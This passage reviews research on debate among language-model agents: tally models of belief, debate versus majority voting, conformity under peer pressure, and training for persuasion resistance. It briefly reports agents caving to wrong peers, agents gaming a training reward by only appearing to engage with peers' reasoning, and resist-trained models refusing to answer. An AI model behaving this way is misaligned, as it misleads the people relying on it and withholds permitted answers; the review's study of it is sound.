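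This is good evidence that priors matter, but it provides little evidence about speaking order. The simulations varied the topic, the network, the model and the number of persuaders, but not the order of turns. In each round, the listeners all acted at once after the persuaders had posted, and none could see what the others were writing in that round. The design therefore rules out the sequence that removed the right answer from the debate about keys, in which an agent read its peers' answers before writing its own.

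## Whether agreement moves towards the truth

Agents can agree on a wrong answer, so researchers often test whether a debate helped by comparing its final answer with a majority vote on the agents' first answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate among similar agents shouldn't be expected to improve on voting. They support this with a mathematical model and with tests on seven sets of questions.

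### Debate as a tally of answers

In the model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and it gives the answer with that probability. In each round, the agent adds one count for each answer it sees, including its own last one, regardless of the reasoning behind the answer.

Suppose agents A, B and C each start the pencil debate with a tally of two counts for 16, the right answer, and one for 15. Each therefore gives 16 a probability of 2/3. They answer independently, and each adds all three answers to its tally, bringing it to six counts.

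| Right answers among the three | Chance | Shared belief in 16 afterwards | Chance that a second vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 | 74.1% |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 | 25.9% |

The belief rises in some debates and falls in others, but its average stays at (8 × 5 + 12 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 2)/(27 × 6) = 108/162 = 2/3.

The same happens with any starting tally. Let S be the total number of counts and p the belief in the right answer, so that the right answer has pS counts. The agent then sees n answers. If these are right with an average probability of p, it adds np counts for the right answer on average, and its expected new belief is

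(pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where each bet can raise or lower the total but the average change is zero.

A majority vote on the first answers is right if at least two of the three agents are right, which has a probability of 20/27, or 74.1%. Before any debate, voting is about seven points more accurate than a single agent. A second vote after the exchange is right 72.4% of the time, which is the average of the last column. The exchange slightly weakens the vote because the debates that start badly lose more than the ones that start well gain.

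Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote among enough independent agents is almost certain to be right if the right answer is the most likely one. The guarantee holds only for more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the lead of the right answer over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. For small groups, a direct calculation like the one above is more informative.

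### A shared belief is not a shared answer

After the exchange, the three agents have the same belief, but each still picks its answer at random from it. They would all give the same answer 33% of the time before the exchange and 39% after it. Further rounds would raise this to only about 46%, because each round makes up a smaller share of the growing tally. In the twelve-round debates of Batra and colleagues, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups became unanimous. The model leaves out whatever makes agreement this common.

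When all agents agree, the group is right exactly as often as its average member. If debate made every group unanimous but left the average agent's accuracy at 67%, the group would also be right 67% of the time, seven points below a vote on the agents' first answers. To match the vote, a debate that ends in unanimity has to make individual agents more accurate. It could do this without any good arguments if every agent adopted the initial majority's answer.

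In the model, agreement also becomes a weaker sign of truth. Three matching answers are right 89% of the time before the exchange and 85% of the time afterwards, because the later answers are less independent and so provide less evidence.

### Debate against voting on seven sets of questions

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in synchronous debates where every agent read all the others' responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

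| Questions | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
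| Choosing the better of two responses | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

On average, voting beat debate, and longer debates did worse. The same happened with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, where voting averaged 72.4% and debate's average fell from 69.3% after two rounds to 67.6% after five. The Qwen groups averaged less than a single agent after three and five rounds of debate, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single agent. With both models, a version of debate in which one central agent combined the others' responses did worse than a single agent.

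In the Qwen groups, voting's average advantage over two-round debate came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, debate matched or slightly beat voting, with an average lead of 1.3 points. Each of those sets had between 126 and 300 questions, so such a small lead could be due to chance.

Voting helped so much in arithmetic because the copies' wrong answers mostly differed. When the wrong answers all differ, two matching right answers are enough to win a vote among five. In medicine, five copies that are each right 78.7% of the time would have a correct majority on 93% of questions if their mistakes were independent. The vote was right on only 79.4%, so the copies must have mostly failed on the same questions.

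The results also depend on how a program finds the final answer in an agent's text. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0% on the school mathematics problems. When they instead used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some of the early evidence that debate beats voting may therefore come from a program failing to read correct answers.

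The pattern also appeared with stronger models, though the differences were small. Qwen2.5-32B got 94.3% of the school mathematics problems right by voting and 94.0% by debate. On four sets of questions, three GPT-4 agents scored within about 1.5 points of their vote after one, two or three rounds of debate.

### Does individual accuracy stay constant?

If the tally model is right, the average accuracy of individual agents should stay level from round to round. Choi and colleagues report that it stayed nearly level for most sets of questions. In formal logic, however, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first debate round to 40.5% in the fifth.

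These lines also appear to begin after the agents have read one another's answers. In arithmetic, a Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time on its own, but the agents' average was 54.0% in round one and then stayed near 50%. A fall of 27 points in a single exchange doesn't fit a constant expected belief. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have caused the fall by cutting off longer debate responses before the final answer, but Choi and colleagues don't test this.

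A more direct test supports the model. The researchers ran the next round five times from the same answers and compared its average accuracy with that of the previous round. In debates on formal logic, where each agent read only some of the other agents' answers, the difference was at most 2.3 points in each of the six comparisons. Average accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant from one round to the next even when it changes over the whole debate.

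### Groups of unequal agents

The theorem requires that the answers an agent counts are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. It also holds for agents that read only their own earlier answers, so the theorem predicts no average gain from reflection either. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, however, reflection made individual GPT-4o agents more accurate on disputed questions, and it improved the group vote's accuracy as much as debate did.

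The condition can fail when agents read only some of their peers. Suppose three agents stand in a line, each starts with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After the exchange, their beliefs in the right answer, starting from that end, are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent reads everyone, so the answers it counts next have an average probability of 38% of being right. Its own belief is 40%, so its expected belief falls slightly.

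It also fails for individual agents in a group of mixed ability. Suppose one strong agent has nine counts for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and two weak agents each have four for the right answer and six for the wrong one. After one exchange, the strong agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 82%, while each weak agent's rises from 40% to 44%. The group's average stays at 56.7%.

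Choi and colleagues show that this average stays constant if all agents read one another and have tallies of the same size. An agent with a larger tally is harder to persuade, so the outcome changes if one side has larger tallies.

| Strong agent's counts, right and wrong | Each weak agent's counts, right and wrong | Average belief before | Expected average after one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 4 and 6 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
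| 90 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| 9 and 1 | 40 and 60 | 56.7% | 54.4% |

Even without arguments, then, a mixed group moves towards the truth if the more accurate agents are the ones that hold their positions, and away from it if the less accurate agents are.

### Giving right answers more weight

An agent that reads its peers' reasoning can give some answers more weight than others. In the example with three identical agents, suppose a right answer adds two counts and a wrong answer adds one. The expected belief then rises from 66.7% to 73.6% in one exchange, and a second vote is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the first. If wrong answers add two counts and right answers add one, the expected belief falls to 59.2%. Debate can therefore improve on voting if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

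Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which an agent that reached the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, the Qwen groups averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a vote. But this version requires the answer key, and it preserves every right answer, even one an agent found by luck.

They also tried two versions that don't need the answer key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. After two rounds, both averaged about 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below voting. That makes sense, since the vote already uses the majority's answer.

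Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use their peers' confidence when revising. If more confident answers are more often right, right answers get more weight and the expected belief in them rises. They also started debates with a varied set of answers chosen from a larger pool. The two methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so some of the gain may come from better problem-solving.

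Starting with varied answers helps only if agents can recognize the right one. Suppose eight of ten candidate answers to the pencil question are 16 (the right answer), one is 15 and one is 14. A selection of three different answers must include one of each, which reduces the share of right answers from 80% to a third. Agents that merely count answers would then do worse than if the three were chosen at random. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety can't lower the chance of success assumes that this chance never falls as the number of different answers grows.

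### When one good argument can win

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate beats a majority vote on the models' first answers. This is the opposite of what Choi and colleagues concluded, but the proof rests on different assumptions.

In their theory, an agent treats its peers' responses as evidence about which concept, or way of understanding the task, is right. In the pencil question, one concept is that every pupil needs a pencil, so the school has to round up. Another is that the task is ordinary division, so 15.17 packs become 15. The agent starts with some belief in each concept, then multiplies it by how likely each response would be if that concept were right.

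Suppose the agent initially favours neither concept, and that an answer without reasons is three times as likely under its own concept as under the other. If A answers 16 while B and C answer 15, the odds for rounding up are 3 to 9, which gives a belief of 25%. If A adds its remark about the two pupils without pencils, and this makes A's response 20 times as likely under rounding up as under rounding down, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%. A's good argument then outweighs two wrong answers, which could not happen if every answer counted the same.

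The theory assumes that agents are most accurate when they use the true concept, that the question makes this concept more plausible, and that no agent rules it out. It also needs a seed, meaning at least one first response that fits the true concept better than any other. Hu and colleagues prove that agents are more likely to answer correctly after reading a set of responses with a seed than a set without one.

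A seed doesn't necessarily make agents more accurate than they were before the exchange. In the example, A's bare answer of 16 is a seed, but it left the agent with a belief of only 25%. The strength of the right response and the number of wrong ones both matter.

The theory also treats the agents' responses as independent evidence once the concept is known. This is reasonable for first answers but much less so after agents have read each other's answers. If all three agents answer 15 in the next round because of what B and C wrote, the theory's odds against rounding up become 27 to 1, even though nobody has added new evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying and shared biases can violate the assumption. In their experiments, where models judged answers to various tasks, debate was still significantly more accurate than voting.

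### Shared misconceptions

The mathematics of concepts comes from an earlier, more pessimistic paper. Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) used it to show how debates can become echo chambers. Each response multiplies the odds in favour of a concept, so repeated answers quickly outweigh all other evidence. Five responses that are each three times as likely under one concept as under its rival turn even odds into 243 to 1. Unlike the tally, this model can produce near-unanimity.

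Estornell and Liu say that a model has a misconception when it rates a wrong concept as more plausible than the true one on more than half of the tasks that the true concept generates. They prove that the agents' average final accuracy in a debate falls as more of them share the same misconception. Adding agents is unlikely to help, since models trained on similar text often learn the same mistakes. Estornell and Liu also prove that the chance that another round changes the most plausible concept approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows.

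These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and compared debate with a single model but not with voting. With six GPT-3.5 agents, ten rounds of debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models are prone to answer with common falsehoods, accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Three GPT-3.5 and three Mistral agents together scored 52% on those questions, less than GPT-3.5 alone.

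Estornell and Liu then removed responses that were too similar to each other or less relevant to the question, and had a model find and correct misconceptions in the rest. This raised the GPT-3.5 group's score on TruthfulQA to 69%. Part of that gain may come from the extra correction step, which could also help a single agent.

### Can both theories be right?

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that the theories of Choi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues are compatible because they describe different conditions. They argue that debate is neutral when similar agents exchange answers symmetrically, and corrective when some responses carry a stronger signal. The simplest example of a stronger signal is a response that is right.

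Both theories can hold, but the presence of a right answer isn't enough to distinguish them. In the example with three tallies, at least one agent answers correctly in 26 of 27 cases, but the expected belief doesn't rise. For it to rise, the agents also have to give right answers more weight than wrong ones.

Yoa and colleagues built a system in which a leading agent first answers alone and consults peers only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is uncertain. They prove that this improves accuracy by at least

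P(uncertain) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer supplies a right seed and δ is the improvement when the leader reads one. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, ρ is 60% and δ is 20 points, the gain is at least 3.6 points. But the proof assumes that, on average, consulting peers does no harm when none of them has a good answer. Experiments with mixed groups give reason to doubt that assumption.

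### Correct answers abandoned in mixed groups

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups debated for two rounds on five random samples of 100 questions from each of three collections. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate on all three collections and Mistral-7B was the least accurate. The table shows how often the majority answer was right before and after debate for some of the groups.

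| Group | Common sense | General exam (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% to 74.8% | 81.4% to 82.2% | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% to 59.4% | 65.8% to 58.8% | 90.2% to 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% to 50.2% | 51.8% to 43.6% | 82.6% to 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% to 46.8% | 40.0% to 28.0% | 61.0% to 64.8% |
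| 1 of each | 66.6% to 65.4% | 57.8% to 63.4% | 86.8% to 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy on common sense in all ten groups and on the exam in seven. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six groups and fell in four. Many of these changes are within the margins of error, but the average fall of 3.4 points on both common sense and the exam is harder to attribute to chance. Groups with GPT-4o-mini in the majority lost little accuracy, and the largest losses were in groups of the two weaker models.

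Three Llama agents also did worse after debate on all three collections, so mixing models isn't the only cause of the decline. A weaker member doesn't always do harm, either. In the sequential debates of Xu and colleagues, mixed teams were slightly more accurate than their strongest member alone.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, so the exchange moved these groups away from the truth. An accurate agent has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If it starts with 75 right answers out of 100 and abandons 10% of them, it has to correct 30% of its 25 wrong answers to stay at 75.

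Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by promising agents a payoff for each correct answer and telling them to maximize it. They took the idea from experiments in which paying people for correct answers reduced political bias. Such a prompt can't make a model more accurate if the model can't tell which answer is right. With the promised payoff, agents didn't abandon right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

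### Corrections in debates about cause and effect

Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, found the opposite balance in debates between two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other read that answer, looked for flaws and gave its own. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise they continued for up to four turns in total, and either could change its answer.

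In one example, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The models were asked whether talent affects how hard these students work. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes, citing the correlation. Qwen3 replied that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, since those with less talent must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer to no, which was correct.

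The table compares the first speaker's initial answer with the final answer, apparently for the debates that each model opened.

| Type of question | Qwen3, first to final | DeepSeek-R1, first to final |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two things occur together | 93.8% to 96.2% | 90.7% to 94.6% |
| What happens if someone intervenes | 89.8% to 93.5% | 77.3% to 89.1% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 71.5% to 80.4% | 67.9% to 80.0% |
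| All questions | 84.2% to 89.4% | 78.0% to 87.5% |

Corrections far outnumbered new errors. On the hardest type of question, the models disagreed in about a quarter of cases and accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, so corrections must have exceeded new errors by about 40% of the disputed cases. In 577 of the corrected cases, the first speaker had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. Only 148 debates ended without agreement.

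Always accepting Qwen3's first answer would have been right about 84% of the time, so the gain doesn't come only from adopting the better model's answers. But the study had no reflection control, so some of the gain may come from checking an answer a second time. Vamosi and Forkert also note that the questions date from 2023 and may have been in the models' training data.

### Why the results differ

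The experiments use different baselines. Vamosi and Forkert compare debate with one model's first answer, while Choi and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues compare it with a vote. Debate can do better than a single first answer but worse than a vote, as it did for the Llama groups that Choi and colleagues tested. With only two agents, a vote can't settle a disagreement. Choosing between their answers at random would be right as often as the two agents are on average, which leaves more room for discussion to help.

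The yes-or-no format also helps. When two agents disagree on such a question, exactly one of them must be right, whereas on an exam with several options both can be wrong. Vamosi and Forkert also let the models debate only when they disagreed, so a pair that agreed on the right answer couldn't talk itself out of it. Wynn and colleagues had their groups debate every question.

Some arguments are also easier to check. A reader can verify that selecting admitted students creates a correlation, or that 15 packs leave two pupils without a pencil. One of the common-sense questions is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, with options including wearing out, falling apart and disintegrating. An argument is unlikely to settle this, so an agent has little to go on except how many peers chose each option.

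Besides having checkable questions, the models have to be able to check the arguments, since debate did worse than voting in arithmetic, where answers can be checked. The two models that Vamosi and Forkert tested reason at length before they answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning at length made listeners harder to mislead. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

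### Newer models

There is little evidence on whether debate makes the strongest models of 2026 more accurate. On ordinary exam questions, debate may have little left to correct. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of 4,900 questions. Settling all of these correctly would have raised the group's score by at most 2.9 points. Any further gain would have had to come from questions where all five copies began with the same wrong answer. A useful test would need questions on which strong models disagree.

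Qian cites two results from 2026. Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods at equal computing budgets and found that debate or other ways of combining answers did best at some budgets, while a vote on one model's repeated answers did best at others. Pappu and colleagues found cases where a team did worse than its most expert member.

Qian's own debates included three GPT-5.6 models but used opinion questions, so they can't show whether changes of position were improvements. They do show that a prompt can easily produce the appearance of agreement. When the prompt told agents to seek common ground, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the peer, depending on the models and group size. When it told them to test the peer's position, 10% to 19% did. Few agents changed their chosen option, so expressions of agreement are poor evidence that any agent has changed position, let alone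 that the group is right.

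## When a model should yield to another

A debate can improve on a vote if the models in it give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, therefore score models on two rates. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers give the right one. A model with good persuadability scores high on both.

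### Yielding less and yielding better

Suppose an agent and a peer disagree on 100 questions. The agent is right on 50 of them and the peer on the other 50.

| Agent | Resistance | Receptivity | Right answers after reading the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields often | 40% | 60% | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Yields rarely | 80% | 20% | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Yields selectively | 80% | 60% | 40 + 30 = 70 |

The agent that rarely yields keeps 20 right answers that the first agent gives up, but it also misses 20 corrections, so the two agents are equally accurate.

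Accuracy can also rise without better judgement. If the agent had started with 80 of the 100 questions right, it would have ended with 44 right by yielding often, or 68 by yielding rarely. Yielding rarely does better here only because the agent started with more right answers than wrong ones.

An odds ratio separates judgement from general willingness to yield. With receptivity C and resistance R, the odds of accepting a right answer are C/(1 − C) and the odds of giving one up are (1 − R)/R. Dividing the first by the second gives

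D = CR / [(1 − C)(1 − R)].

D is 1 for the first two agents and 6 for the selective one. Multiplying both odds by the same factor changes how often the agent yields but does not change D.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models gave up 62.9% of their right answers when every peer was wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when every peer was right. Comparing these two rates is risky because they come from different questions. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may make the right answer harder to recognize. It is safer to compare the same model before and after a change.

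### Prompts that make a model firmer

Hussain and Nielbo asked 23 open models questions, first alone and then with a message that several peers all agreed on a different answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity. They then tested five prompts meant to protect models from wrong peers.

The strongest of the earlier prompts, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore helps only if the model is right and its peers wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse. Hussain and Nielbo also wrote a prompt that told the model to favour neither the majority nor its first answer, and to change only for a reason it could name. This prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. On each of three sets of questions, the results for the five prompts and for the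 version without any of them fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose.

Asking the models to reason before answering was the only exception. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it did not clearly change either rate. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing their results, but a rater who knew nothing about the study put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups.

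They attribute the difference to the information available to the model. A model can be prompted to trust itself more, but a calculation gives it evidence that doesn't come from its peers. In the pencil debate, agent B can multiply 15 by 12 and find that 180 pencils aren't enough. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), agents supply such evidence to one another. Each agent writes advice for a particular peer, so B would receive an explanation of where its calculation went wrong, not just another answer.

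Personality prompts have not done much better. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight and tried every combination in five-round debates between two agents. The prompts ranged from a troublemaker, who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a peacemaker, who puts harmony above accuracy. The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions.

| Pair | Better model alone | Debate, no personality prompts | Worst combination | Best combination |
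|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B agents | 85.5% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The Qwen pairs did worst when both agents were peacemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but the mixed pair did best with two troublemakers. The best combinations beat debates without these prompts by about one point at most, and choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions exaggerates even that gain. None of them did as well as a single Qwen agent.

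Yao and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini rated agents as more sycophantic when they abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is partly circular, because the rating instructions count changing an answer to match a peer as a sign of sycophancy. The agreeableness prompts of Xu and colleagues changed influence much more than accuracy, and an intervention in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* suppressed the adoption of peers' answers both when it helped and when it hurt.

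### Training a model to resist and accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, which trains models on examples of both behaviors. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first answer trivia questions independently. They then discuss each question, and a program explores several ways the conversation could go.

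Suppose A has answered the pencil question with 16 and B with 15. The program generates A's next turn twice, once prompting A to be accepting and once prompting it to resist. In the accepting version, A switches to 15, and the branch ends because the two agents agree. In the resisting version, A repeats 16, and the program generates three replies from B, one arguing from logic, one from emotion and one from credibility. These branches form a dialogue tree.

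Each turn then gets a score:

score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all replies to it.

If two of B's three replies give 16, A's refusal scores 1 + 2 = 3, while its acceptance of 15 scores 0. The refusal becomes the preferred reply in a training pair. When an agent starts with a wrong answer and its peer is right, accepting the peer's answer should be the preferred reply.

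However, the sum can favor the wrong answer. If B wrongly refuses to accept 16 and A repeats 16 in all three replies, the refusal scores 3, while accepting 16 scores only 1 because agreement ends the branch. The problem doesn't arise on the last turn, which has no replies.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the more common examples of resisting, so that half of the pairs taught each behaviour. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization, which minimizes

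loss = −log σ(β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))]).

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia dialogues, half of which tested each rate.

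| Training | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training a model only to resist persuasion or only to accept it damaged the other ability. Training only to resist didn't even improve the 70B model's resistance on this test, partly because some versions refused to answer questions. Balanced training also helped when a user challenged an answer without giving a reason. After the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the trained model's stayed at about 73%.

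Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Before the 70B model was trained, the pair averaged about 75% accuracy when the 8B model spoke first and 69% when the 70B model did. Training the 70B model left the first figure at about 75% and raised the second to about 73%. Speaking first was a disadvantage here, unlike in the debates of Xu and colleagues, because both agents had already answered independently and the first speaker was the first to face a disagreement.

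The trained model seems to choose whichever answer it assigns the higher probability. The probabilities that the 8B version assigned to the two answers predicted about 96% of its decisions to keep its own or switch to its peer's. How confident the messages sounded had no significant effect. Such a model can switch to a correct answer that it failed to produce but can recognize, though the method gives it little protection against a false answer that it already considers likely.

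### Later training

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended balanced training to safety questions. Over three turns, they tried to persuade a Llama-3.1-8B model of a right or a wrong answer. They also tried training the model only to resist persuasion, and prompting it to be cautious but accept correct information.

| Version | Knowledge: resistance | Knowledge: receptivity | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptivity |
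|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 98.7% | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 5.2% | 98.6% | 19.0% | 87.3% |
| Trained to resist | 93.4% | 14.4% | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| Trained in both directions | 26.5% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked far better on safety questions than on knowledge questions. The model may have learned which answers are safe, since its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. Its initial accuracy on knowledge questions stayed at about 37%, so it often had little basis for rejecting a wrong argument. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) continues this line of work by preparing reasoning models to compare competing solutions and correct errors using feedback from peers.

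### Giving more weight to confident answers

In the tally model of debate, every answer that an agent reads adds one count. Zhu and colleagues let an answer add a count equal to its stated confidence, between 0 and 1. If p is an agent's belief in the right answer, S its total count, W the total confidence it reads, and W₁ the part attached to right answers, then

new belief = (pS + W₁)/(S + W).

This is a weighted average of the old belief p and W₁/W, the share of the confidence placed on right answers. The belief therefore rises whenever that share is greater than p.

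In the earlier example, each of the three agents had two counts for 16 and one for 15, so each had a belief of 66.7% in the right answer, 16. The table shows what one exchange does to that belief on average.

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Expected belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 66.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 61.7% |

In this model, agents do harm when they express more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Agents that claim 80% confidence in every answer are overconfident but do no harm. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that belief in the right answer rises on average if average confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the result can fail when confidence in right answers varies a lot.

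They trained models to state their confidence honestly with the reward

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w),

where w is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question earns the most, on average, by stating 0.7. Before training, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, where 50% is guessing. Training raised both figures to about 76% and 75%.

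A second stage taught agents to use one another's confidence. Some took a shortcut by no longer discussing their peers' reasoning, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". That reward may encourage agents to appear to engage with their peers' reasoning as much as it encourages them to actually do so.

Here is the average accuracy over the six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
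|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied first answers, trained to choose the best | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied first answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The fourth row shows results from training without the confidence reward. Adding that reward raised Qwen's score by 2.0 points and Llama's by 0.9, so confidence seems to add a benefit beyond practice at choosing answers.

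Confidence is a less useful signal once agents have read their peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer had first given it a probability of about 90%, and the wrong answer they switched to only 6%. After the pressure, the wrong answer's probability was 79 points higher, so a rule that trusts confident answers would favour the error. Untrained models also don't reliably defer to confident peers. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models gave up 18.6% of their right answers on MMLU when unanimous wrong peers claimed to be certain, compared with 22.8% when the peers made no such claim.

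### Starting from different answers

To vary the starts, Zhu and colleagues generated ten first answers and chose the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of debates with at least one right first answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Final accuracy was only about one percentage point above that of a majority vote, so the agents often failed to recognize the right answer when it was available. The comparison slightly favours varied starts, because the selection drew on ten answers and the vote used five.

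Making the models' choice of words more random didn't produce the same variety. Qwen often wrote the same answer in another style or even another language.

### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

In Yoa and colleagues' system, the leading agent consults peers only when it is unsure of its answer. One peer then challenges the answer, another offers support, and an expert agent may follow. The process ends as soon as the leader's probabilities no longer indicate doubt.

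The signal predicted errors. On 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.5% when the least likely part of the answer had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% when that probability was below 50%. The table shows accuracy and average length on the same set of 500 problems.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens | GPT-4.1-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
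| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate of three | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| Adaptive debate | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

The saving in text is large, but the lead over voting is less than a point and could be chance. The scores are a little odd, since GPT-4.1-mini on its own did better on a set of only the hardest problems (79.8%) than on this general one. How a program read the answers may have affected the scores.

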